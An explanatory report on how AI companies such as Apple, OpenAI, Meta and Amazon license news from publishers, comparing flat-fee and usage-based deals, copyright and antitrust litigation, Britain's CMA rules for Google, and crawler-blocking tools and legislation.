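Five of Apple's 21 named partners also have deals with Meta: CNN, Condé Nast, Newsmax, People Inc. and USA Today Co. At least one of them, People Inc., will be able to compare Meta's flat fee with what Apple pays for much the same journalism.

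### What has happened to OpenAI's deals?

OpenAI signed most of the early agreements, and its May 2024 deal with News Corp is still the usual benchmark for the price of news. OpenAI said in *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) that it could display News Corp's articles in answers and use them "to enhance its products". Tobitt lists this as permission to use the articles in OpenAI's language models. The Journal put the deal's value at more than $250 million over five years, including credits for using OpenAI's technology.

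The contract will last until about May 2029 if it runs the full five years. News Corp was still able to sell much of the same journalism to Meta. In late November, Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker kept by a public relations trade site, still listed the OpenAI agreement as the largest on record for a publisher.

OpenAI kept signing publishers in 2025. Its earlier deals with Axel Springer, Le Monde and the publisher now called People Inc. had allowed training. It signed Schibsted, The Guardian and The Washington Post between February and April 2025, and those announcements instead describe summaries, extracts and links in ChatGPT. None of the three gave a price. Its three-year agreement with Axios, from January 2025, pays for four new local newsrooms.

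Three more agreements followed in 2026:

- The Brazilian newspaper Folha dropped a lawsuit against OpenAI and signed a commercial deal instead, Tobitt reported in June.
- The French publisher Le Figaro signed on 18 November. OpenAI says the partnership covers summaries and excerpts from current reporting and archives, with links to the original stories.
- Future (2026), the British publisher of specialist magazines and websites such as Tom's Guide, announced on 3 December that it had renewed its partnership.

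Future renewed its deal with OpenAI even though it had told investors in December 2024 that the original was "not financially material". Either OpenAI improved the terms, or Future thinks a small payment and a place in ChatGPT's answers are better than no deal.

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, quotes an observation that OpenAI seemed to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. OpenAI's deal with Le Figaro does not fit that pattern, since it already had one with Le Monde. It is hard to tell whether any older agreements have lapsed, because publishers often announced them as "multi-year" without an end date, and neither side has much reason to announce when one expires.

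### Microsoft's marketplace

Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace lets AI companies license articles from many publishers. People Inc. announced in November 2025 that it would join, with Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, as the first buyer. Microsoft pays according to use and wants other companies to buy articles there too. When it launched the marketplace more widely in February 2026, Microsoft said publishers would set their own licensing terms and receive reports on how buyers used their work.

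That gives a publisher a say in the price, which Apple has not publicly offered, but it does not guarantee sales. If People Inc. asked too much for a recipe, Copilot could use somebody else's, and People Inc. would earn nothing.

People Inc.'s chief executive, Neil Vogel, compared Microsoft's pay-per-use deal to ordering à la carte and OpenAI's deal to an all-you-can-eat meal. A month later the company also agreed to a flat fee from Meta, so it evidently did not see payment by use as a replacement for flat fees.

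Other companies are trying variations on the same idea. *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models* (Southern, 2026) compares Microsoft's marketplace with Google's contribution pilot and two schemes from Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for many websites, called Pay Per Crawl and Pay Per Use. If an AI company's crawler collects an article once and its assistant uses the stored copy in 1,000 answers, a charge for crawling produces one payment, while a charge for use could produce 1,000.

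### Amazon's other deals

Amazon has also agreed to pay by use. On 2 March 2026 Reach, which publishes the Mirror, the Express and many local British newspapers, announced a deal covering Alexa and Amazon's Nova AI model. Reach's chief executive, Piers North, told staff that payment depended on usage instead of "one flat fee for universal access", and that this gave the company more control and "more visibility". North did not disclose a price.

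It is unclear whether Reach sold training rights. North wrote that its articles "support" Nova, which could mean that Amazon trains the model on them or only that Nova reads them when it answers a question. Payment by use fits the second meaning better, because there is little use to count when a model is trained on an article.

Condé Nast and Hearst signed narrower multi-year deals with Amazon in July 2025. Amazon uses their articles in Rufus, its shopping assistant, to answer questions about what to buy. Neither the price nor the payment rule is public. A magazine's review of coffee machines is more valuable to Amazon here than its political coverage because a good shopping answer may lead directly to a sale.

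### Perplexity shares its revenue

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, began by offering publishers a share of the revenue from advertisements that appeared beside answers referring to their articles. Gannett, now USA Today Co., joined in July 2025. Its deal included shared advertising revenue, but the full terms were not disclosed. Gannett's articles also became available to Comet, Perplexity's web browser.

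A share of revenue depends on use, but unlike a per-use rate, it pays the publisher only when the use earns revenue. If Perplexity uses an article 10,000 times in answers without advertisements, the publisher earns nothing from those uses.

In August 2025 Perplexity announced Comet Plus, a $5-a-month subscription. It said publishers would get 80% of the revenue and that it had set aside $42.5 million to start with. Perplexity divides the money based on people's visits to a publisher's pages, citations in its answers, and the use of pages by AI agents carrying out tasks.

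At 80%, each subscriber contributes $4 a month to publishers, or $48 a year, so about 885,000 subscribers would produce $42.5 million in a year. The starting pool protects publishers while the service is small. After that, their income depends on whether people pay for it. Apple's pool doesn't seem to depend on subscriptions in this way.

Individual publishers' earnings from Comet Plus are not public. Le Monde signed a separate agreement with Perplexity in May 2025 that allowed Perplexity to use its articles in answers but not for training. Le Monde did not say how Perplexity would pay.

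### Anthropic buys election results

Anthropic reportedly made its first deal with a news publisher, the Associated Press, just before the American midterm elections in November 2026. IT之家's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026), a Chinese account of a report in the trade magazine Adweek, says the deal allowed Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to show the AP's results live on election night, with credit. Adweek had two unnamed sources. Neither company disclosed the deal's price or length.

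Anthropic had refused to sign such deals, arguing that American law allowed it to collect publishers' articles without a licence. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, asks whether the agreement is a one-off or the start of a larger bill.

A one-off is quite possible, because election results are an unusual product. AP gathers vote counts from across the country and declares winners, and a chatbot that gives wrong results, or gives them an hour late, is of little use on election night. A company could pay for such a feed and still maintain that it does not need permission to use ordinary articles.

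### How the deals compare with Apple's

The table covers the main arrangements of 2025 and 2026. It includes two programmes for members of the News/Media Alliance and a new collective scheme, because they also pay by use or share revenue. "Reported" means the information comes from the press rather than from one of the parties.

| AI company and publisher | Date | Payment rule | Sum and duration | Rights | Source of the terms |
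|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Apple**: 21 named companies and others | Nov 2026 | By use, from a pool | $100 million by a third-hand account; multiyear when proposed | Grounding; training unknown | Reported |
| **Amazon**: The New York Times | May 2025 | Probably a flat fee | $20–25 million a year; multiyear | Both | Sum reported; rights official |
| **Amazon**: Condé Nast, Hearst | July 2025 | Unknown | Undisclosed; multiyear | Use in Rufus; training unknown | Reported |
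| **Amazon**: Reach | Mar 2026 | By use | Undisclosed | Grounding; training unclear | Reach |
| **Meta**: People Inc. | Dec 2025 | Flat fee | Undisclosed; multiyear | Grounding; training unclear | People Inc. |
| **Meta**: CNN, Fox News, Le Monde, USA Today Co., The Daily Caller, The Washington Examiner | Dec 2025 | Unknown | Undisclosed; multiyear | Grounding; training unclear | Meta; duration reported |
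| **Meta**: News Corp | Mar 2026 | Probably a flat fee | Up to $50 million a year; at least three years | Both | Reported |
| **Meta**: Newsmax | July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Both | Reported |
| **Meta**: Condé Nast | By Nov 2026 | Unknown | Unknown; multiyear | Unknown | Reported |
| **OpenAI**: Axios | Jan 2025 | Unknown; includes money for four newsrooms | Undisclosed; three years | Grounding | Axios |
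| **OpenAI**: Schibsted, The Guardian, The Washington Post | Feb–Apr 2025 | Unknown | Undisclosed | Grounding | Official |
| **OpenAI**: Folha, Le Figaro, Future (renewal) | 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Grounding for Le Figaro; others unclear | Official, except Folha |
| **Microsoft**: People Inc. | Nov 2025 | By use | Undisclosed | Grounding | People Inc. |
| **Perplexity**: Le Monde | May 2025 | Unknown | Undisclosed | Grounding only | Le Monde |
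| **Perplexity**: Gannett | July 2025 | Share of advertising revenue | Undisclosed | Grounding | Gannett |
| **Perplexity**: Comet Plus publishers | Aug 2025 | 80% of subscription revenue | $42.5 million to start | Grounding and use by agents | Perplexity |
| **ProRata**: News/Media Alliance members that opt in | Mar 2025 | 50% of revenue from answers | Varies | Grounding | Official |
| **Bria**: News/Media Alliance members that opt in | Mar 2026 | By use | Varies | Grounding | Official |
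| **Yahoo**: Internet Licensing Collective | Nov 2026 | Pool, judging by the comparison with Spotify | Unknown | Use in AI search | Reported |
| **Anthropic**: Associated Press | Nov 2026 | Unknown | Undisclosed | Election results with credit | Reported |

ProRata is a start-up with an AI search engine that uses only licensed articles, and Bria makes AI tools for businesses. The Yahoo agreement is the newest of the collective schemes. Guaglione (2026) reported it on 12 November in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*. A collective lets an AI company sign one contract instead of hundreds, which could help publishers too small for Meta or Apple to approach.

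### Is payment by use replacing flat fees?

Since Apple's proposal became public, commentators have often described the market as moving from flat fees to payment by use. The table contains 30 arrangements if each publisher counts separately and Apple's deals, Comet Plus and the three collective schemes count once each. Sorted by date, they look like this:

| Payment rule | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
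| Flat fee, known or probable | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| By use or as a share of revenue | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Unknown | 13 | 6 | 19 |

Of the 11 deals whose payment rule is known, eight pay a variable amount and three pay a flat fee. Variable payment was already more common in 2025, when four of six deals used it. In 2026 four of five did, but one more disclosed flat fee that year would bring the share back to four of six.

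The unknown cases could also reverse the result. Fifteen of the 19 are deals with Meta or OpenAI, which press reports associate with guaranteed fees. If all 15 pay a flat fee, flat fees lead by 18 to eight. Many of them may, because publishers are more likely to mention an unusual payment rule than an ordinary one. Reach's chief executive described payment by use as a selling point, while the publishers with conventional contracts mostly talked about reaching new readers.

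The count also treats a programme with hundreds of publishers as one arrangement. Variable payment would be far ahead if each publisher were counted separately, since more than 500 publications had joined ProRata by June 2025. Flat fees account for much more of the reported money. Amazon's payments to The New York Times and Meta's to News Corp add up to as much as $75 million a year, while none of the variable deals has a confirmed annual payment of $10 million or more to one publisher.

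The individual companies have not all moved in the same direction either:

- Amazon agreed to what looks like a flat fee with The New York Times in 2025, and then to payment by use with Reach in 2026.
- Microsoft agreed to fixed annual payments to the business publisher Informa in 2024, and then built a marketplace that charges by use.
- Meta seems to have gone the other way, from compensating Reuters when it used its stories to paying People Inc. a flat fee.
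- Perplexity has shared revenue with publishers since 2024, so it had no flat-fee system to leave.
- OpenAI has announced no change in how it pays.

Payment by use has spread to more companies, and Apple's deals are important because so many large publishers joined at once. But Meta was still agreeing to large fixed payments in 2026, and there is no sign that OpenAI has stopped doing so. For now, both systems are in use, often at the same publisher.

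A related claim, that AI licensing deals are becoming less likely to include training, has better support. It comes from Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 of these deals, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). OpenAI's announcements fit this claim, but Meta's deals with News Corp and Newsmax both reportedly include training, so the change depends partly on the buyer.

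### Why headline sums mislead

The best-known figure, OpenAI's $250 million for News Corp, covers five years. Spread evenly, that is $50 million a year, the same as the most that Meta will reportedly pay annually. The two companies may therefore be paying at about the same rate, though an article that compares $250 million with $50 million makes OpenAI's payments look five times as large.

Part of the $250 million also comes as credits for OpenAI's technology. Credits are worth their full value only if the publisher would have bought the technology anyway. For example, if News Corp received $5 million in credits but needed only $2 million of services, the other $3 million would count toward the $250 million but pay for no journalism. The actual split between cash and credits is not public.

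Other deals mix journalism and technology without putting a price on either. When OpenAI (2025) announced its agreement with The Guardian, it said the newspaper would also introduce ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of the chatbot, across the company. It did not say whether The Guardian would get this for free. If the newspaper pays for it, some of the licence money goes back to OpenAI.

Advertising can complicate the sums in the same way. Axel Springer's expanded partnership with Microsoft in 2024 covered advertising and cloud computing as well as AI and journalism. If an AI company promises to buy $10 million of advertising from a publisher, it could count that towards the value of the deal, but the publisher gives up space it might have sold to somebody else.

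Headline figures can also be too low. Informa told investors that Microsoft would pay an initial fee of more than $10 million, followed by three more annual payments. Calling this a $10 million deal leaves out the later payments. The figure is still one of the best available because Informa published it itself.

Most of the other figures come from unnamed sources. Everything-PR warns that most of the deals it lists have not been confirmed by both parties. The Wall Street Journal is the only source of the figures for News Corp's deals with OpenAI and Meta and for Amazon's deal with The New York Times. The Journal's reporters may have good sources at News Corp, which owns the paper, but News Corp also benefits when other AI companies believe that licensing its journalism costs $50 million a year.

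Repeated reporting makes a few exceptional payments look like the going rate. *Apple partners with news organisations to expand access to news content* (Olma, 2026), a post on the German site iPhoneBlog, says that seven other AI companies already pay publishers up to $50 million a year. That is literally true, but only one publisher reportedly receives that much. Rijo notes that the large direct deals go mostly to the biggest groups.

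### What appears in publishers' accounts?

Company accounts are more reliable than press reports because a listed publisher can face serious penalties for inventing revenue. But the accounts rarely separate AI licensing from other income.

People Inc.'s "licensing and other" revenue reached $52.7 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 49% from a year earlier, according to *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (Rijo, 2026). That was 18% of its digital revenue and 13% of its total revenue of $409.9 million. The category includes Apple News and other partners as well as AI companies, so AI companies accounted for at most 13% of total revenue.

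Revenue in this category must have been about $35 million a year earlier, so it grew by roughly $17 million. If Meta's new flat fee and the Microsoft deal had produced all of that growth, they would account for about 4% of the company's revenue. Apple News probably produced some of it, since the company named it and Meta as significant contributors. Davies does not mention Microsoft as one, so usage-based payments may have been small so far, though a company can leave a useful source of income out of an earnings call.

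These results also predate Apple's announcement of the Siri AI deals, and any payments for Siri AI could fall into the same category as Apple News payments.

USA Today Co. provides even less detail. 24/7 Wall St.'s *USA TODAY (TDAY) Q3 2026* (2026) gives quarterly revenue of $519.2 million, 48% of it digital, but no figure for AI licensing. If Meta paid the company the reported maximum it pays News Corp, that would be $12.5 million a quarter, or 2.4% of USA Today Co.'s revenue. Meta could be paying it much less.

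News Corp's reported deals with OpenAI and Meta could together bring in about $100 million a year, a little over 1% of the group's revenue of about $8.5 billion in its 2025 financial year. That percentage understates the payments' importance to its newspapers, because News Corp also earns a lot from property websites and books, which the AI deals do not cover.

The New York Times depends even less on its AI fee. It added 420,000 digital subscribers in the third quarter of 2026, according to *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines* (Katz, 2026). If each paid $10 a month, they would bring in about $50 million a year, at least twice what Amazon reportedly pays. Many will start on a cheaper introductory offer, but even $5 a month from each would roughly match Amazon's payment.

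## What bargaining power do publishers have?

The price of a news licence depends largely on what would happen to each side without one. Suppose an AI company earns an extra $10 million a year when its assistant can answer questions on the subjects one newspaper covers. If it could earn $9 million of that using other outlets' coverage, the newspaper's work adds only $1 million, so the company has no reason to pay more than that. If the newspaper expects to lose $200,000 a year in advertising because people who get answers from the assistant stop visiting its site, it should ask for at least that much. The two sides will then settle on a price between $200,000 and $1 million.

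If the company can use the newspaper's pages without permission, a deal changes neither the company's $1 million benefit nor the newspaper's $200,000 loss. The newspaper would gain from accepting almost any sum, while the company would pay mainly to avoid a lawsuit or a loss of access. Publishers therefore have more bargaining power if they can stop AI companies from using their work, and if that work is hard to replace.

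### What could Apple use instead?

Apple can already answer many questions about the news without its named partners. When Scire asked about Boston on the day of the announcement, Siri AI linked to the front pages of the city's main newspaper, The Boston Globe, and two local television stations, none of which Apple had named as a partner. Its two links for the day's top news included a roundup from a site called DailyAI. Its links for the weekend's news led to a South African news site and a press release about supply chains.

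These results come from a few questions asked on one day, and some of the sites could belong to unnamed partners. Still, they suggest that Apple's alternative to licensed news is a mixture of good journalism and whatever else its search finds. That is adequate for a major story that dozens of outlets cover, but much worse for an investigation that only one newspaper has published, especially if the article is behind a paywall that Apple's crawler does not cross.

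A technology company can also do without news altogether. In 2023 Canada passed a law to make large platforms pay news publishers, and Meta responded by removing news from Facebook and Instagram there. Apple would find this harder, because an assistant that did not discuss the news would compare badly with ChatGPT.

### Do AI companies need permission?

The fair use doctrine in American law allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors, including whether the new use is "transformative" (serves a different purpose from the original) and whether it harms the market for the original. Courts have not yet settled how fair use applies to AI companies' use of news. The table lists the main cases and an important step in each.

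| Case | Main issue | Important step |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times and others against OpenAI and Microsoft | Training on articles and using them in answers | All sides asked for a ruling without a trial, September 2026 |
| Five Canadian news organisations against OpenAI | Copying articles for ChatGPT | An Ontario court agreed to hear the case, November 2025 |
| A group of publishers against Cohere, an AI company | Summaries that replace articles | A judge let the claim continue, November 2025 |
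| Book authors against Anthropic | Training on books and keeping pirated copies | $1.5 billion settlement, September 2025 |
| Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence | Copying legal summaries to build a rival product | A judge rejected fair use, February 2025; Ross appealed |
| Penske Media against Google | Antitrust claims over AI Overviews | A judge dismissed the claims, September 2026 |

The Times sued OpenAI in December 2023. Judge Sidney Stein in New York is considering its case together with those of other news companies, including the technology publisher Ziff Davis. OpenAI argues that existing law lets it train on publicly available works and that nobody owns the facts in a news report, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). OpenAI relies on two California rulings that found training on books to be fair use. The Times replies that the authors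 in those cases did not show that AI answers competed with their books, and argues that ChatGPT does compete with its journalism.

OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. OpenAI's figure is about one reproduction in every 830,000 chats, which suggests that people rarely use ChatGPT to read whole articles for free. But it excludes summaries, which can also save readers a visit to the newspaper's website.

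*Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, describing AI products as "largely substitutive" and an "existential threat" to publishers. His message makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that its products do not compete with publishers' work, though it does not prove that any particular article lost readers.

The American government supports OpenAI in a brief, where the United States (2026) warned that misunderstanding fair use would end up "hindering American prosperity and economic mobility". Stein does not have to follow this view, but the brief lowers publishers' hopes that Washington will strengthen their position.

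The possible damages are large enough to affect negotiations even if publishers are more likely to lose than win. American law normally sets a minimum of $750 for each infringed work if the owner registered it in time. For 10.8 million articles, that would be $8.1 billion, and even a 10% chance of owing that much is an expected cost of $810 million. The actual sum could be far lower, because many articles might not qualify and a court might count a whole day's newspaper as one work.

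Stein had not ruled on the main questions by 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Axios expected a decision in the following months on whether all or part of the case should go to trial in 2027.

### Training may be legal even if grounding is not

Apple's announcement concerned grounding, so a ruling that covered only training would leave Apple's legal position uncertain. Grounding an answer in an article replaces the article more directly than training a model on it does, because the reader might otherwise have looked for the answer in the newspaper.

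The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, made this distinction in a brief that supports neither side. Rijo reports that the foundation considers training ChatGPT's models probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably not. The news publishers argue that neither practice is fair use and that OpenAI had no implied licence, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

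If Stein accepted Wikimedia's view, publishers would lose much of their power to charge for training but gain power over grounding. But copyright does not protect facts, so an assistant that took one number from an article and wrote its own sentence would have a better defence than one that paraphrased the article paragraph by paragraph.

The Cohere case concerns such paraphrases. Its plaintiffs include five of Apple's named partners: The Atlantic, Condé Nast, The Guardian, the Los Angeles Times and the Toronto Star. The plaintiffs argued that Cohere's summaries followed their articles too closely, and the judge found the argument strong enough for the case to continue. That decision did not settle whether Cohere had broken the law.

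The Toronto Star, The Globe and Mail and Postmedia sued OpenAI in Canada in November 2024, together with the broadcaster CBC and the news agency The Canadian Press. The first three, or their owners, have since sold Apple access to their content. They evidently see no contradiction between suing an AI company that did not pay and licensing to one that does.

In September 2025, authors including Grady Hendrix and Jennifer Roberson sued Apple for copyright infringement, alleging that it had trained its models on pirated books. News licences would not resolve those claims, but they do give Apple permission from some of the companies best able to bring new ones.

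The Anthropic settlement, which publishers sometimes cite as a guide to what AI companies should pay, is a poor guide to the price of an article that a newspaper put online for anyone to read. The settlement works out at about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, but it concerned pirated copies that Anthropic had downloaded and kept. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use.

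### Why antitrust claims against Google failed

Publishers find it especially hard to bargain with Google because it sends them so many of their readers. PPC Land's *Penske Media says Google's forced choice broke longstanding web bargain* describes Penske Media's argument that Google used its search monopoly to force publishers to supply material for AI answers. If Penske wanted people to find Rolling Stone through Google, it also had to let Google summarise Rolling Stone's articles.

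Judge Amit Mehta dismissed that case and a similar one by the education company Chegg on 30 September, writing that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate". Mehta acknowledged the harm to publishers, but Montti (2026), in *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims*, describes a gap between that harm and the conduct that federal antitrust law covers. Mehta was not generally sympathetic to Google, and had ruled in 2024 that it held an illegal monopoly in search.

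The decision weakens one threat that American publishers could make in negotiations with Google. It does not settle whether AI Overviews are legal under copyright law, because Penske brought an antitrust case.

### Britain's rule for Google

Britain has dealt with the same problem through regulation. On 3 June 2026 its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their work out of its AI products without losing their ordinary place in search results. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) covers training and grounding, in Google Search and in other products such as Gemini. It also forbids Google from retaliating by lowering a publisher's ranking in other countries.

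Most of the order took effect on 3 December, but Google has until March 2027 to let publishers exclude individual pages from grounding in Search. According to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026), the rule applies to what users in Britain see, wherever the publisher is based, but Google plans to offer the controls worldwide.

Page-level control could help publishers negotiate. A newspaper could leave its routine reports in AI Overviews, where they might attract some readers, and withhold its investigations until Google paid for them. If it had only a single switch for the whole site, it would have to withhold the routine reports too.

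The order also gives publishers more information. From 3 December, Google had to report how many clicks they get from AI Overviews in Britain (Dobler 2026, *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen*). A publisher that knows it gets 50,000 visits a month from AI Overviews can estimate what it would lose by leaving. Without the report, only Google would know that number, and the publisher would have to guess.

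Even so, leaving may hurt a newspaper. AI Overviews has more than 2.5 billion users a month worldwide, according to Google figures in InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026). A newspaper that withdraws alone leaves that audience to its competitors, so the threat to leave would be much stronger if many newspapers left at once.

Many publishers, including the BBC and The Guardian's owner, considered the controls a weaker remedy than making Google use separate crawlers for search and AI. The CMA decided that controls would work about as well and be more proportionate. It did not order Google to pay anyone. It expects the controls to help publishers negotiate and will watch whether Google signs more deals. It has not ruled out further measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value".

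The European Commission opened its own antitrust investigation in December 2025. It is examining whether Google compensates publishers properly and whether they can refuse AI use of their content without losing access to Search, as Abu-Fadel reported. A finding against Google could affect many more publishers than the British order, but the investigation does not give publishers a right to refuse AI use in the meantime.

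Neither action applies to Siri AI. A publisher that wants to keep its work away from Apple has to use Apple's own controls or block Apple's crawler.

### How does a website keep crawlers out?

The usual method is robots.txt, which a crawler can read before it collects any pages. A simple one looks like this:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

The first two lines allow Googlebot, Google's search crawler, to visit the site. The asterisk in the third line stands for every other crawler, and the last line is a request for them to stay off the whole site. Apple has long told website owners that its crawler, Applebot, follows the instructions for Googlebot if a file names Googlebot but not Applebot. This file would therefore allow Applebot too, and a publisher that wanted to exclude it would have to name it.

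A robots.txt file doesn't stop a web server from sending a page to a crawler that requests it. About 30% of AI bot visits in the last quarter of 2025 went against explicit robots.txt instructions, according to TollBit research that Talking Biz News cites. TollBit sells tools for charging bots for access, so it benefits when publishers worry about bots.

*The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Journal's publisher, Dow Jones, began disallowing all bots on its consumer news sites unless it has approved them. The Journal's list of exceptions has more than 60 entries, including three bots from OpenAI, which pays Dow Jones's parent company, News Corp. Dow Jones told Deck that the change signals to other companies that they must negotiate for access.

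A publisher that disallows unwanted bots by name will miss any it has not heard of, and the analytics company Known Agents tracks more than 2,000 connected with AI. Disallowing every bot by default avoids this problem, but only about 2% of the 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites that Known Agents examined do so.

Blocking particular AI bots is far more common. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training* reports that, in one analysis, 34% of the 50 biggest news sites disallowed all 11 AI crawlers. Those sites included the BBC, the Associated Press and The Telegraph, all of which later appeared on Apple's list. Refusing free access evidently did not prevent these publishers from selling access, and it may have helped them do so.

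### What does a hard block add?

Network-level blocking stops a request before the page leaves the server. A company such as Cloudflare sits between the website and its visitors and checks each request for signs of automation, such as the address it came from or how fast the visitor is requesting pages. If the visitor appears to be an unwanted bot, Cloudflare refuses to deliver the page, even if the bot ignores robots.txt.

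Cloudflare handles about 20% of the web, according to CJR's *Cloudflare blocks AI bots from scraping web content without permission*, and has changed its default so that site owners must opt in to allow AI crawlers. This especially helps small publishers, who get some protection without having to find and configure it.

People Inc. went further and began blocking every unapproved bot at the start of 2026. Deck reports that the number of bots it blocked rose from about 2,000 to more than 30,000. People Inc. signed with Apple after this change, but it had already signed with OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. The new policy therefore cannot explain those three deals, although the company's earlier blocks might have helped.

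A scraper can still be hard to tell from a human reader if it identifies itself as an ordinary web browser and sends its requests through home internet connections. If Cloudflare made its filters strict enough to catch every disguised bot, it would also block some subscribers.

Blocking also protects only the copy on the publisher's own site, not wire stories on other websites or competitors' summaries of a scoop. A publisher that licenses its articles widely therefore has to control access to its partners' sites as well as its own.

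A publisher's threat to block Apple is fairly credible, though, because most publishers would probably lose far fewer readers by excluding Applebot than by excluding Googlebot. Apple cannot easily argue that a block would hurt the publisher more than it would hurt Apple.

### Can publishers charge for each visit?

Cloudflare has experimented with letting websites charge crawlers, as an alternative to admitting them for free or blocking them. Under this system, called pay per crawl, the website sets a price, and the crawler gets the page only if the company running it agrees to pay. In principle, even a small publisher could earn money from hundreds of AI companies without negotiating with any of them.

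Another scheme, Really Simple Licensing (RSL), started in September 2025 with support from companies including Reddit, Yahoo and People Inc. It lets a website add machine-readable licence terms to robots.txt. The terms can allow free use with credit, charge for each crawl, or charge each time an AI answer uses the page. RSL cannot force an AI company to accept these terms, so a publisher still needs to block crawlers, get a court ruling or rely on the company's goodwill to get paid.

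It is unclear how much publishers have earned from either scheme. A website would earn $10,000 a month if crawlers paid for 10 million pages a month at a tenth of a cent each, the lowest price that Prebid's guide mentions. That might pay for one or two reporters at a local newspaper, but few local newspapers have enough pages to reach that number, and a crawler that keeps copies has little reason to pay for the same page again.

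Blocking may benefit large publishers mainly by prompting licensing talks. Reuters, which also disallows bots by default, accepts that robots.txt is non-binding. Alphonse Hardel, who leads its licensing business, told Digiday that it strengthens the message "if you want this, let's have a conversation" (*Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*). That works for a company whose reporting many buyers want, but AI companies may simply skip a small-town newspaper that disallows their scrapers.

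### A bill against disguised bots

The proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would make it riskier for AI companies to evade these controls. Members of both parties introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026, and two senators followed in November. According to Brown (2026), in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*, the House bill would require bots to disclose their identity and purpose, including whether the operator intends to use pages for training or grounding. It contains two separate bans:

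- Nobody could use an undisclosed bot in a way that is reasonably likely to damage or burden a website's technical or commercial operation.
- Nobody could intentionally disguise a bot as a human visitor in connection with a generative AI service.

The penalties could reach $53,000 per violation, according to *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (Stan, 2026). The bill would not require AI companies to pay for news or obey robots.txt, but it would let publishers see who was visiting their sites and decide whom to block. Publishers would also have better evidence of how much a company had taken when they asked it for a licence fee.

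The bill is supported by 131 organisations, according to the News/Media Alliance's *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026). Opponents include the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn’t Target Bad Bots*, Daly and Noble (2026) accept that aggressive crawlers can slow websites down or take them offline, but argue that the bill misses the harmful bots and hurts everyone else.

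The bill could also hurt journalists. A reporter who wants to know whether a shop charges different customers different prices may send automated requests from several places. If each request revealed the investigation, the shop could change its behaviour. News organisations that support the bill would need to be sure its exceptions protected their own reporters.

The bill is unlikely to affect negotiations soon. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and if the bill has not passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

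### Why size matters

Large publishers can use nearly all of these tools. The New York Times spent almost $11 million on AI litigation in 2024, a sum that would bankrupt many local newspapers. News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, can tell AI companies to pay "or we'll sue you", as Deck quotes, and they have reason to believe him. A large group can also withhold many titles at once, which makes its work harder for an AI company to replace.

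Small publishers have also brought cases, with less success. The owners of local newspapers in Arkansas and Mississippi sued Google over its AI search features and other practices. Mehta dismissed their case in March 2026, finding that they lacked standing and had not plausibly shown that Google had monopoly power in online news, according to Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026).

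A small newspaper has some bargaining power when it is the only source for a local story, but if only forty people ask Siri AI about that story, Apple loses little by answering badly. Millions of people ask about the subjects a national newspaper covers, but many other outlets cover them too, which weakens its position. A publisher has the most power when it has exclusive reporting that many people want.

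Collective licensing could help small publishers. Suppose ten local newspapers cover the same state's government. An AI company can lose any one of them without much effect on its answers, so none can charge much alone. If all ten negotiated together, the company would have to choose between paying and having almost no coverage of the state. It would also negotiate one contract instead of ten, which matters because a separate contract with a small newspaper may cost more to negotiate than the newspaper's articles are worth to the company.

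The News/Media Alliance offers its members such a programme. The Alliance negotiates terms with an AI company, and each member decides whether to take part. The buyers so far include ProRata and Bria, which are both much smaller than OpenAI, Google or Apple. The programme has saved members the work of negotiating, but it has not yet given them a contract with the most important buyers.

Letting members choose also limits the Alliance's power. An AI company that dislikes the group's terms can approach the best-known members separately, leaving the rest with less to sell. The Alliance could not easily organise a boycott to prevent this, because American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to fix prices or refuse to deal.

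### Who is missing from Apple's list?

Many large publishers are not among Apple's 21 named partners. The missing publishers include The New York Times, News Corp, Reuters, Bloomberg, the Financial Times, The Economist, NBC News, Fox News, NPR, Penske Media and the Daily Mail's owner. In continental Europe, Apple named neither Axel Springer nor Le Monde.

These publishers did not necessarily turn Apple down. Apple said it had many more partners than it named, and any of them could be among the unnamed ones. Others might still be negotiating, or might never have received an offer. Apple might also have postponed deals in places where people cannot yet use Siri AI on an iPhone.

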